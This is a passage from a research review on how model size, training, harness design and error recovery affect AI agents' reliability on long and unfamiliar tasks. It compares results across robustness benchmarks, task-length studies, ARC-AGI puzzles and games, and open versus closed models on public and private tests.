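Having the model write out its reasoning before acting helped even more. After training in ALFWorld, a model that reasoned this way scored 30.5% in WebShop, while one that didn't scored 1.0%. In one comparison, the model without reasoning did better in ALFWorld itself, by 77% to 73%, so a developer who tested only the training task would have chosen the agent that was worse at new tasks.

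During later training, the preliminary practice protected performance in the environments it included but made performance in Sokoban, which it left out, more vulnerable. After WebShop training, the Sokoban score fell by 36% relative to its starting value, whereas it rose slightly in a model that had skipped the practice. Preparing an agent for a set of expected tasks can therefore make it worse at a task outside that set.

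The obvious way to prepare a model for new environments is to train it in more of them. In *Agent-World*, increasing the number of training environments from zero to almost 2,000 raised the average score on four kinds of test from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller improvements after the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters also improved as their training environments increased from 50 to 85. It describes diminishing returns because going from 75 to 85 environments helped less than going from 50 to 75, but the smaller gain could also be due to adding fewer environments.

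### Larger models under the same changes

Lv and colleagues trained only a 7B model, Liu and colleagues only an 8B one, and Xi and colleagues nothing larger than 7B. These experiments show that small agents with narrow training are fragile. They don't show that size is the cause, because a large model with the same training might have come to depend just as much on the names of its tools. Other work has compared sizes on trained tasks. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), for example, reports that a 7B model learned faster and reached higher success rates than 1.5B and 3B models, but that comparison didn't involve changed tools.

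*AgentRobustBench* comes closest to the missing experiment. It applies the same disturbances to three groups of models built on Qwen3. The models within each group have similar training but different sizes. One group is Qwen3 itself, and the other two had further reinforcement learning, one with MUA-RL and the other with LoopTool. The middle columns give the loss in points.

| Model | Accuracy, undisturbed | Duplicate tools | Misleading names | Failed calls | Accuracy, disturbed |
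|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 67.3 | 17.1 | 40.9 | 29.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.9 | 14.3 | 46.4 | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 52.4 |
| MUA-RL 8B | 67.8 | 15.6 | 40.1 | 22.9 | 47.9 |
| MUA-RL 14B | 62.8 | 9.0 | 33.4 | 20.2 | 47.0 |
| MUA-RL 32B | 68.3 | −1.0 | 39.7 | 21.8 | 52.7 |
| LoopTool 8B | 71.4 | 17.3 | 42.9 | 29.6 | 47.6 |
| LoopTool 32B | 77.9 | 12.0 | 50.9 | 39.6 | 50.8 |

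The 32B models scored 3 to 8 points higher than the 8B models on disturbed tasks. But in most cases they also scored higher on undisturbed tasks, and their scores fell about as much as the 8B models' when something changed. Failed calls lowered the 32B model's score more than the 8B model's in two of the three groups. Noisy wording lowered every model's score by less than 5 points.

Duplicate tools are the exception, because the loss shrank as model size increased in all three groups. This is some evidence that larger models are better at telling similar tools apart. Each loss has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single difference.

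Training changed the results about as much as size did. The 3B model trained on disturbed examples scored 46.3% on disturbed tasks, close to the 8B and 14B MUA-RL models, while the 3B model with ordinary training scored 40.4%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' repair program raised the score of the 35B Qwen3.5 model, which has 3B active parameters, from 63.5% to 84.5%, almost as large a gain as the 9B model's.

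A 32B model is only mid-sized, and the closed model in the benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini, has no published size. o4-mini's score fell 32.6 points when names were misleading and 27.6 points when calls failed, within the range of the open models. The benchmark also uses single requests, so it doesn't test whether larger models are better at stopping errors from building up over many steps.

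## How model size affects the length of task an agent can finish

On long tasks, a model that is only slightly more reliable at each step could have a large advantage.

### From one step to a whole task

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before, and can't repair a mistake. It finishes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. To find the length $H_s$ at which its success rate falls to $s$, set $p^{H_s}=s$ and take logarithms:

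$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p},\qquad H_{0.5}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}\approx\frac{0.69}{1-p}.$$

Under this approximation, which holds when $p$ is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can finish.

| Success per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 200 steps | Length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | under 0.1% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | under 0.1% | 14 steps |
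| 99% | 82% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 693 steps |

A model that succeeds on 99.9% of single steps scores almost the same on a short test as one that succeeds on 99%, but it can finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that progress can seem to slow on short benchmarks while the length of task that models can finish keeps growing fast.

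The formula may also help explain why the 9B Qwen3.5 model came close to the 397B one on function calling but scored 13.4 against 46.1 on MCP-Mark. If every MCP-Mark task took 20 steps, success rates of 90% and 96% per step would produce roughly those scores.

### Where the formula fails

Agents can recover from mistakes. If an agent succeeds at 99% of steps and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate is 99.5% per step, and the task length it can finish half the time doubles to 138 steps. A recovery rate near half is realistic. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within an attempt and found that agents recovered unaided from 56.8% of the later errors. They recovered from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type and 47.5% when the types differed.

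The surrounding system can also catch errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, by sampling several answers at each step and voting on them. Without correction, a model would need to get 99.99993% of moves right to finish half the time. Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another, because a wrong move then rarely wins the vote.

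Errors can also lead to more errors, which makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 attempts by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, from which the formula predicts about 33% on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to persist in an error once they have made it. However, the average over all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts a fall to roughly 34%. Some models therefore declined faster than predicted, but this was not true in general.

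It is hard to settle how model size affects the length of task an agent can finish by comparing different tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord found that a constant risk of failure per minute fitted METR's data well, so that doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. In 2026, Ord concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on.

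Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve of success against task length can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for each hour of a hard one. It finishes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, it would finish only 49% of the two-hour tasks. The risk therefore seems to fall over time, even though it is constant within each task.

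Zhao looked at repeated runs of the same tasks, which are more informative, and found signs that the risk rises for five leading models in one release of METR's data. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Human time may also be too imprecise a measure of difficulty. A clearer answer requires giving models the same task at several lengths.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

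Sinha and colleagues used a task that tests only execution. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, adds its number to a running total and outputs only the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the right answers are 88, 57 and −7. The model needs no plan, because it is told which word to use at each turn, and no outside knowledge, because the prompt contains every number.

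The models were Qwen3 at 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B, and Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B. All except the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes, and the smaller models fell below 50% sooner. With a constant success rate of 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped to 50% until turn 69. Dropping to 50% by turn 15 implies an average success rate of only about 95% per turn, so the models must have become less reliable as they went on.

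In both families, larger models kept going for more turns, and the gap between small and large models widened as tasks got longer. A few of the errors were formatting errors, which were more common in small models. Qwen3-8B, for example, sometimes wrote out the sum where only the answer was allowed. These errors were too rare to explain most of the decline.

Larger models do better on this task even though nothing in it is unfamiliar, so this advantage of size is different from the one in the argument about unforeseen tasks. When Sinha and colleagues tested looking up a number and adding two numbers separately, the models were almost perfect at both over many turns. The models made mistakes when they had to keep a running total while looking up the next number.

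### The effect of a model's own errors

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set of totals, a chosen share of which were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

With a fully correct record, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and models with over 200B parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the record contained more errors, even for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Larger size therefore solved the problem of a long context but not self-conditioning, which is Sinha and colleagues' term for the drop in accuracy caused by errors in the record. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers.

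When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, earlier mistakes no longer made later ones more likely. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely text, and their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Prompting Gemma 3 to think step by step didn't remove the effect of earlier mistakes, and neither did telling models to check their previous total. Voting over several answers barely lengthened the run of correct turns.

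Reasoning also let models do far more within a turn. When Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably handle even four without reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size, handled over 100. Among other 2025 models, GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. With reasoning switched on and ten words per turn, larger models in each family still lasted longer.

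Keeping a running total is much simpler than an agent's work, where several actions may be acceptable and the agent can undo some mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also read failed attempts on agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks), though they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

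*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how recording a failed tool call with its error message changes the probability that a model will choose that call. It tested six models of 135M to 1.7B parameters. Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, so every model faced identical mistakes. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the harness recorded the failure to 0.54 afterward, although the error message was supposed to lower it.

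Most of the harm came from the text of the call being in the context. A neutral reply that didn't mention failure still produced 83% of the effect. When the harness replaced the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong, about three-quarters of the effect disappeared. An instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition more common, because the model then had the same context that had led to the mistake.

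Another drawback of deleting the record is that it doesn't undo what the action changed. If an agent books the wrong meeting and the harness erases that step, the meeting is still in the calendar. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes this problem, which could not appear in the running-total task because there is nothing outside the record to repair.

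In Gumaan's experiment, larger models were less likely to repeat a recorded failure. The probability was 0.88 for the 135M SmolLM2 model, 0.75 for the 360M one and 0.48 for the 1.7B one. The larger models were no better at using the error message. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found a similar trend in programming. The 1.5B and 3B models were less likely to produce a working program when shown their own failed attempt than when starting afresh, but at 7B the difference had disappeared. Perhaps larger models are less prone to copying a particular mistake but no less prone to becoming generally less accurate after many mistakes.

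### Longer workflows at three sizes

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen models of 1.7B, 8B and 27B on chains of table operations, such as filtering rows and then sorting them. At each step the agent saw all the tables made so far and two possible next actions, one of them correct. If the agent chose the wrong action, the system rejected it and left the tables unchanged. The agent could attempt up to twice as many actions as the task required. The table shows how many of 20 tasks each model completed.

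| Model | 8 actions | 16 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 0 | 0 |
| 8B, untrained | 1 | 0 |
| 27B, untrained | 19 | 16 |
| 1.7B, trained on 4-action tasks | 5 | 0 |
| 1.7B, trained at the tested length | 20 | 17 |
| 8B, trained at the tested length | 20 | 20 |
| 27B, trained at the tested length | 20 | 20 |

The very large gap between the 8B and 27B models disappears after training on tasks of the right length, and even the 1.7B model nearly catches up. But a 1.7B model trained only on four-action tasks completed all 20 four-action tasks and failed every 16-action one. Developers who expect long workflows can train a small model for them, but they may greatly overestimate the model if they test it only on short ones.

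The untrained models' results also show how much recovering from errors matters. From the fifth action on, the 27B model chose the correct next action 82% of the time. At that rate, it would have completed the last 12 actions of a 16-action task about 9% of the time without retries. But it completed 80% of the tasks, and every attempt included at least one rejected call.

The 8B model chose correctly about 56% of the time. If each retry had also had a 56% chance of being correct, the model would have completed roughly four in five of the 16-action tasks within its 32 calls. It completed none, probably because it kept repeating calls the system had already rejected.

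These models differ in generation as well as size. The 27B model is from the newer Qwen3.8 generation, and Nie and colleagues warn against attributing the results to parameter count. The display also affected scores. When it hid the contents of every table not needed for the next action, the untrained 8B model's score on 16-action tasks rose from 0 to 16. This gave the model a lot of help, because choosing which tables to show required knowing the right action. A model could also come to depend on that help. An 8B model trained with the shorter display completed 49 of 50 tasks with it and none with the full display.

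Other comparisons find smaller effects of size. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured how many reasoning steps models could work through before their accuracy broke down. The larger of two Llama models managed 28 steps and the smaller 20, and two Qwen models managed 28 and 19. The fitted trend implies that a model with ten times as many parameters can work through only about 45% more steps. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), an untrained 14B Qwen3 model scored 22.0% on the longest command-line setting and the 235B model scored 28.3%. Training brought the 14B model up to about the 235B model's level, but Kimi K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, scored 53.3%.

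The strongest models also get worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write working 3D simulations in which one mechanical event triggers the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high with 13 steps as with a few. Its score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish, and that nobody has established how much of the ability comes from the model itself.

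### Wandering in a computer environment

A small model can also waste its steps without making any identifiable mistake. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a basic virtual computer with a command line and a file editor, then set them problems in mathematics, science, reading long documents and following instructions. The models could install software, search files or write programs, but were not told which of these would help.

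The untrained 4B Qwen3 model averaged 23.7 turns per task, while the six stronger models averaged 12.6. It spent under 3% of its turns on each of the useful activities that Cheng and colleagues counted: fetching outside resources, managing files and running calculations. Giving it a computer lowered its mathematics score from 46.0% to 32.5%, while a 30B Qwen3 coding model, with 3B active parameters, improved from 26.0% to 41.5%.

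Cheng and colleagues then trained both models by reinforcement learning on general reading tasks, with the documents stored as files, often among irrelevant ones. The 4B model's average fell to 7.0 turns, and it used the computer's functions more often. The 30B model's average barely changed, from 9.5 turns to 10.0. The table gives scores with the computer available.

| Test | 4B before → after | 30B before → after |
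|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 → 53.3 | 41.5 → 42.7 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 → 63.3 | 54.0 → 56.7 |
| Following instructions | 29.0 → 38.7 | 40.3 → 38.0 |
| Long documents | 10.5 → 17.6 | 23.9 → 36.1 |
| Software engineering | 11.2 → 12.8 | 45.0 → 48.0 |

None of the 4B model's training data came from the tests, so it had learned a fairly general way of working with a computer. Reinforcement learning on the same reading tasks without the computer raised its mathematics score with the computer by only 0.6 points, so practice with the computer was essential.

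The smaller model's wandering was therefore mostly due to lack of practice, not a fixed limit of its size. But it remained far behind the 30B model on software engineering, which requires finding and fixing faults in real programs. The 30B model specialises in code, which accounts for some of that gap, so the comparison can't show how much is due to size.

### Planning

The running-total experiment is the clearest evidence that execution improves with size, because it gives models the plan and compares different sizes within the same model family. Planning seems to improve with size too, but the evidence is less well controlled.

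Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, separated the two by dividing a web agent into three models: a planner that sets and revises goals, an actor that clicks and types, and a memory manager that supplies relevant past experience. They enlarged one model at a time, from 3B to 32B parameters and then to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fitted a line to the success rate against the logarithm of size. The slope was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager, so enlarging the planner helped about a third more than enlarging the actor.

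That difference is modest and based on a small set of models. Enlarging the planner and the other two models together gave a slightly lower slope than enlarging the planner alone, which suggests that the estimates are noisy. Training a 7B planner with reinforcement learning, while leaving the other two models unchanged, also raised the average success rate from 27.4% to 35.1%.

Larger models can still plan better than smaller ones after both are trained. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* tested agents on TravelPlanner, where they have to build an itinerary that meets many constraints. When trained with one kind of reward, a 7B model scored 15.8 points higher than a 3B model.

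Software that checks plans can matter more than either. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a program that keeps a model of the world as a graph, tests whether each planned action is possible, and repairs the plan or asks for another. On 100 long planning tasks, Qwen3-4B solved 2.4% alone and 75.2% with the program, and Qwen3-8B went from 23.6% to 89.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 38.6% alone and nearly all of them with the program. Claude was still the better planner, but Qwen3-4B with the program easily beat Claude without it. However, someone must first describe the world to the program, as with the harness that tracked objects in ALFWorld.

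Training aimed at long tasks has also brought a mid-sized agent close to much larger models in some fields. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) presents a 35B agent that scored 75.5 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. A Qwen model of the same size scored 67.9, and three models listed as having over a trillion parameters scored 83 to 84. On GAIA, the 35B agent scored 96.0, beating two of those three. But on machine-learning engineering it scored 43.9, while the three larger models scored between 62 and 73.

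## Tests that developers could not train on

Developers may train a model on a public benchmark's questions, either on purpose or because the questions appear in text collected from the web. They can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test rises. Most published scores for small agents could be inflated in these ways. Private benchmarks, whose owners don't publish the questions, reduce this risk, so they are the closest substitute researchers have for tasks that nobody prepared a model for.

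### What a private benchmark hides

Håvard Ihle's *WeirdML* tests whether a model can do machine learning on unusual data. In one task, each example is a set of 512 points, some of which trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, while the rest are noise. The model has 1,000 labelled examples and must write a program that learns to identify the shape. The program may run for two minutes on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. The model then sees the program's output and accuracy and can revise the program four times, with the best of the five attempts counting.

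Leading models solve this task when every shape has the same position, angle and size. When these vary, a program can no longer learn which positions go with which shape, and most models have done little better than guessing. Ihle published six example tasks and keeps the details of the others secret.

The hidden tasks are new examples of a familiar kind of work, since developers train their models heavily on programming and the web is full of machine-learning code. With a company's private booking system, both the tasks and the kind of work are unfamiliar. Private tests also need answers that a program can check, which makes them resemble the tasks developers like to train on.

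Test questions are also hard to keep secret, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers. One example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 of the puzzles as semi-private, because they have been sent to commercial services and some may have leaked. Another 120 are fully private and decide the final scores in the ARC Prize competition.

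### How far open models lag on public and private tests

Ihle (2026) compared open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through a provider's service. The comparison used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, including WeirdML, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

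The method sets a series of threshold scores on each benchmark, usually five points apart. For benchmark $b$ and threshold $s$, the lag is

$$g_{b,s}=t^{\mathrm{open}}_{b,s}-t^{\mathrm{closed}}_{b,s},$$

where each $t$ is the release date of the first model of that kind to reach the threshold. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and passed several thresholds that DeepSeek-R1 passed on 20 January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. When the same two models set several thresholds on one benchmark, they count once. This produced about 110 lags. Ihle placed each at the open model's release date and drew a smoothed trend through each group.

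The calculation excludes any threshold that no open model has reached yet. The result is therefore the age of the closed models that today's open models match, and open models may take longer than that to match today's closed models. In both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

The figure for public tests is consistent with a separate estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* puts the average lag on Epoch's combined capability index at four months, or six under a stricter rule for when an open model has caught up. An early result from WeirdML suggested that private tests might show a longer lag. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis, found that no open model had caught up with o1 on WeirdML after 11 months.

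Several problems could make the private lag look too long:

- To protect their questions, owners of private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise to keep no data. These hosts sometimes serve a model with subtle faults that lower its scores, and such faults are hard to detect.
- Leaks mostly help closed models. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, and commercial services have received the semi-private ARC puzzles.
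- Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass a threshold early through luck.

The private and public groups also contain different tests. All three benchmarks that Ihle classed as reasoning are private, so subject matter could explain part of the difference between the groups. Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so for each threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether a missing model would probably have reached it first. Ihle overruled some of its rejections.

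Ihle suspects that the lag on real work is even longer. Developers train on the kinds of tasks that appear in benchmarks, including private ones, and the large companies with closed models have more business customers, so they can learn from those customers' usage what else to train for. Ihle acknowledges that the data don't test this.

### Small and large models in one family

Leading open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 are very large, so open models' lag of 8 to 10 months comes largely from comparing large models with other large ones. If anything, the lag suggests that size is not the whole explanation for poor results on unfamiliar tasks, because many large enough models still do worse on private tests.

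Comparing models that one developer released at about the same time shows the effect of size better. The table gives scores on ARC-AGI-2 and its easier predecessor, ARC-AGI-1, from ARC Prize's *Results*. Each score cell lists the lighter model's score, then the heavier one's. The last two columns give the heavier model's odds of success divided by the lighter one's.

| Lighter and heavier model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Odds ratio, ARC-AGI-1 | Odds ratio, ARC-AGI-2 |
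|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | 89.0, 96.5 | 61.3, 83.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Inkling 2 Mini, Inkling 2 Small | 84.5, 96.5 | 49.3, 81.7 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, V4 Pro | 89.0, 90.5 | 61.4, 61.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Inkling Small, Inkling | 84.0, 79.5 | 40.1, 36.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Sonnet leads Haiku by 7.5 points on the older puzzles and 22.6 on the newer ones, but the odds ratio hardly changes between the two tests. The newer puzzles are harder, which probably just makes an existing difference more visible, so the wider gap doesn't seem to be strong evidence that Haiku copes badly with novelty. The same pattern appeared in IFBench when models moved from familiar to new kinds of instruction.

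Inkling and Inkling Small, which Thinking Machines Lab released two weeks apart, are the only pair of models here with known sizes and scores on both a private and a mostly public test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026), Inkling Small has 276B parameters, 12B of them active, and both counts are less than a third of Inkling's. It scored 40 on Artificial Analysis' combined index, which is mostly public, against Inkling's 41, and it scored higher than Inkling on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. The smaller size therefore did no visible harm there, though even Inkling Small is far too big for a consumer graphics card.

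Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from a lighter and cheaper line, came out three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that both models score 27% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, which is private, and that Flash scores 93% and Pro 94% on public science questions. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, Flash scores 66% and Pro 74%. There's An AI For That, which collects developers' own figures, lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 72.1% for Flash and 77.1% for Pro. The largest of these gaps is in factual recall, and keeping a test private doesn't reliably widen the gap. Flash's later release may have narrowed the gaps.

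Training for a particular test can easily outweigh size. For a 2025 competition, two NVIDIA researchers fine-tuned a 4B model for ARC-AGI-2. It scored 24.0%, higher than far larger general models at the time. NVIDIA's general-purpose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9% in ARC Prize's results for October 2026. Competitors could not see the test puzzles, but they knew the format and could practise on hundreds of public puzzles from ARC Prize.

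ARC-AGI-3 is the exception, and it is the only one of these tests that requires a model to act as an agent. It replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% and Haiku 5.5 only 2.8%. This is the largest gap between models of the same family on any private test here, and it fits the idea that small models struggle when an environment is new. But Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes, and ARC Prize combines results from two harnesses in one column. The test also tends to produce very high or very low scores, because a model that works out a game's rules usually plays it well.

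### What fits on one consumer card

Epoch AI has also estimated how far models of modest size lag behind the best models. For the smaller models, it considered only open ones that fit on the best gaming graphics card of their time when stored at 4 bits per parameter. The limit was about 28B parameters for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and 40B for the later RTX 5090. It then fitted one trend to the best of these models and another to the best models of any size, and measured the average time gap between the trends.

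| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' combined index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users vote between two models' answers) | 12.4 |

Epoch AI summarises the lag as 6 to 12 months. It warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to specific benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The table gives some support for this, because the longest lag is on LM Arena, where users ask their own questions and developers have no fixed list to prepare for. However, users also vote based on style, and small models were improving faster there than the leading models.

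None of the four measures tests long tasks that involve using tools, and the memory calculation allows for only 8,000 tokens of context, which an agent can use up quickly. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would take about 15 GiB of memory. By its figures, the larger card would then have room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

The data end in August 2025. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough for such a card, scored 42.4% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. It beat Inkling, a model roughly thirty times its size, but OpenAI had reported 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro eight months earlier, so Qwen3.8-27B was more than eight months behind.

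Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats the warning for distilled models, and adds that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall. It also compares models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Between the 32B and 1.5B models, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 83.9% on MATH and from 72.6% to 28.9% on AIME, which is harder. Both tests are public, so a wide gap on a private test may also reflect difficulty alone.

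### How quickly a new test stops being new

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, gives players no instructions. A player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess the goal and then reach it. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a typical person. At release, people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored 0.26%, according to *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*.

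The results rose so fast that the test was nearly solved within eight months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses used to produce the scores. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Hidden reasoning preserved |
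|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.26% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

(The standard-harness scores for November come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score is OpenAI's own result with two settings of its service, which The Decoder reported.)

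Some of the early failure was therefore due to the harness. The same GPT-5.6 Sol model scored five times as much on the same games when the harness let it use its earlier work. A company that tries an agent on an unfamiliar system could likewise blame the model for failures that happen because the harness doesn't keep the model's earlier work.

The rest of the rise has two possible causes, and the scores can't separate them. Models may have become better at exploring anything new. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, invented a compact notation for each game to record objects, rules and plans, and used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. Models may also have improved because developers knew from March onwards what sort of game to expect and could use ARC Prize's public examples, although the individual test games stayed hidden. ARC Prize treats Astra's result as real progress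 towards general ability, but adds that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

Some of this progress came from small models. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to The Duck, an entry from Tufa Labs in which a small open model plays each game by writing and running Python. The prize was only for open-source competition entries, so it doesn't show how close the small model came to the leading models.

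### Robustness or access to training environments

Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks closed models are more robust, meaning their abilities hold up better outside the usual tests. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, he writes that open models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, although they do unexpectedly well on many other tests. Users notice the same weakness in long contexts, and have to restart an open model's work more often than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex. Lambert doesn't consider open models a fundamentally different class, and finds them closer to closed models than many people expected.

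An earlier essay, *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), argues that public tests are easier to overfit and mentions many complaints that Alibaba had tuned Qwen3.5 to benchmarks. Some of the model's odd behaviour may have come from faults in Alibaba's own service. Still, the complaints are a reason for caution about the published Qwen3.5 scores, which provide much of the evidence on how function calling and instruction following change with model size.

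Lambert offers another explanation for the gap, which has little to do with robustness. The richest American companies pay enormous sums for new reinforcement-learning environments, and the companies behind them, often in China, buy those environments later at a steep discount. Open models therefore keep up wherever someone can build an environment that resembles a benchmark, but fall behind in newer fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data are more private.

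If access is the main cause, open models should catch up on each type of task after a delay. ARC-AGI-2 fits this pattern so far. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reached 78.1% in October 2026, about the same as the score Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro eight months earlier. The gap should also be widest on the newest kind of test, as it is between Inkling 2 Small and Sonnet 5.5. Inkling scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 against Sonnet's 83.9%, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3 against Sonnet's 72.4%. A lack of robustness would also produce this wider gap. A task for which neither company had bought or built an environment would distinguish the two explanations.

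### A trial on one company's own data

Funnel, a marketing-data company, ran a test close to that case with Reef, its internal agent, which answers questions using company records, financial figures and customer conversations. Reef had been running into faults in its set-up, including saved instructions that named tables and fields that didn't exist. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Armin Catovic, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which Funnel assigned each new task to either the open model GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8.

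GLM took 7.8 seconds per model call on average and Opus 18.1. But GLM made 19 tool calls per task against 11 for Opus, and took 14% longer to finish. In two runs, GLM sent the same successful database query 113 and 254 times. In one of these runs, the tool showed only the first 20 rows of a result, and GLM kept repeating the query to get the rest, although every reply was the same. Opus worked around most of the faults. Catovic blames the harness as much as the model, and recommends that tools state when a result is only a preview and that the harness stop repeated calls.

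The trial is good evidence that two strong models can differ greatly on a private system, because each task was assigned to a model at random. Catovic gives no figures for how often the answers were correct, so GLM may have been slower without being less accurate. The trial is not evidence about small models, because GLM-5.2 is large. The only hint about size comes from Qwen3.8 27B, a mid-sized model outside the randomised comparison. It showed similar habits at Funnel and used tools about twice as aggressively as GLM.

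## Large models that delegate to small ones or build them

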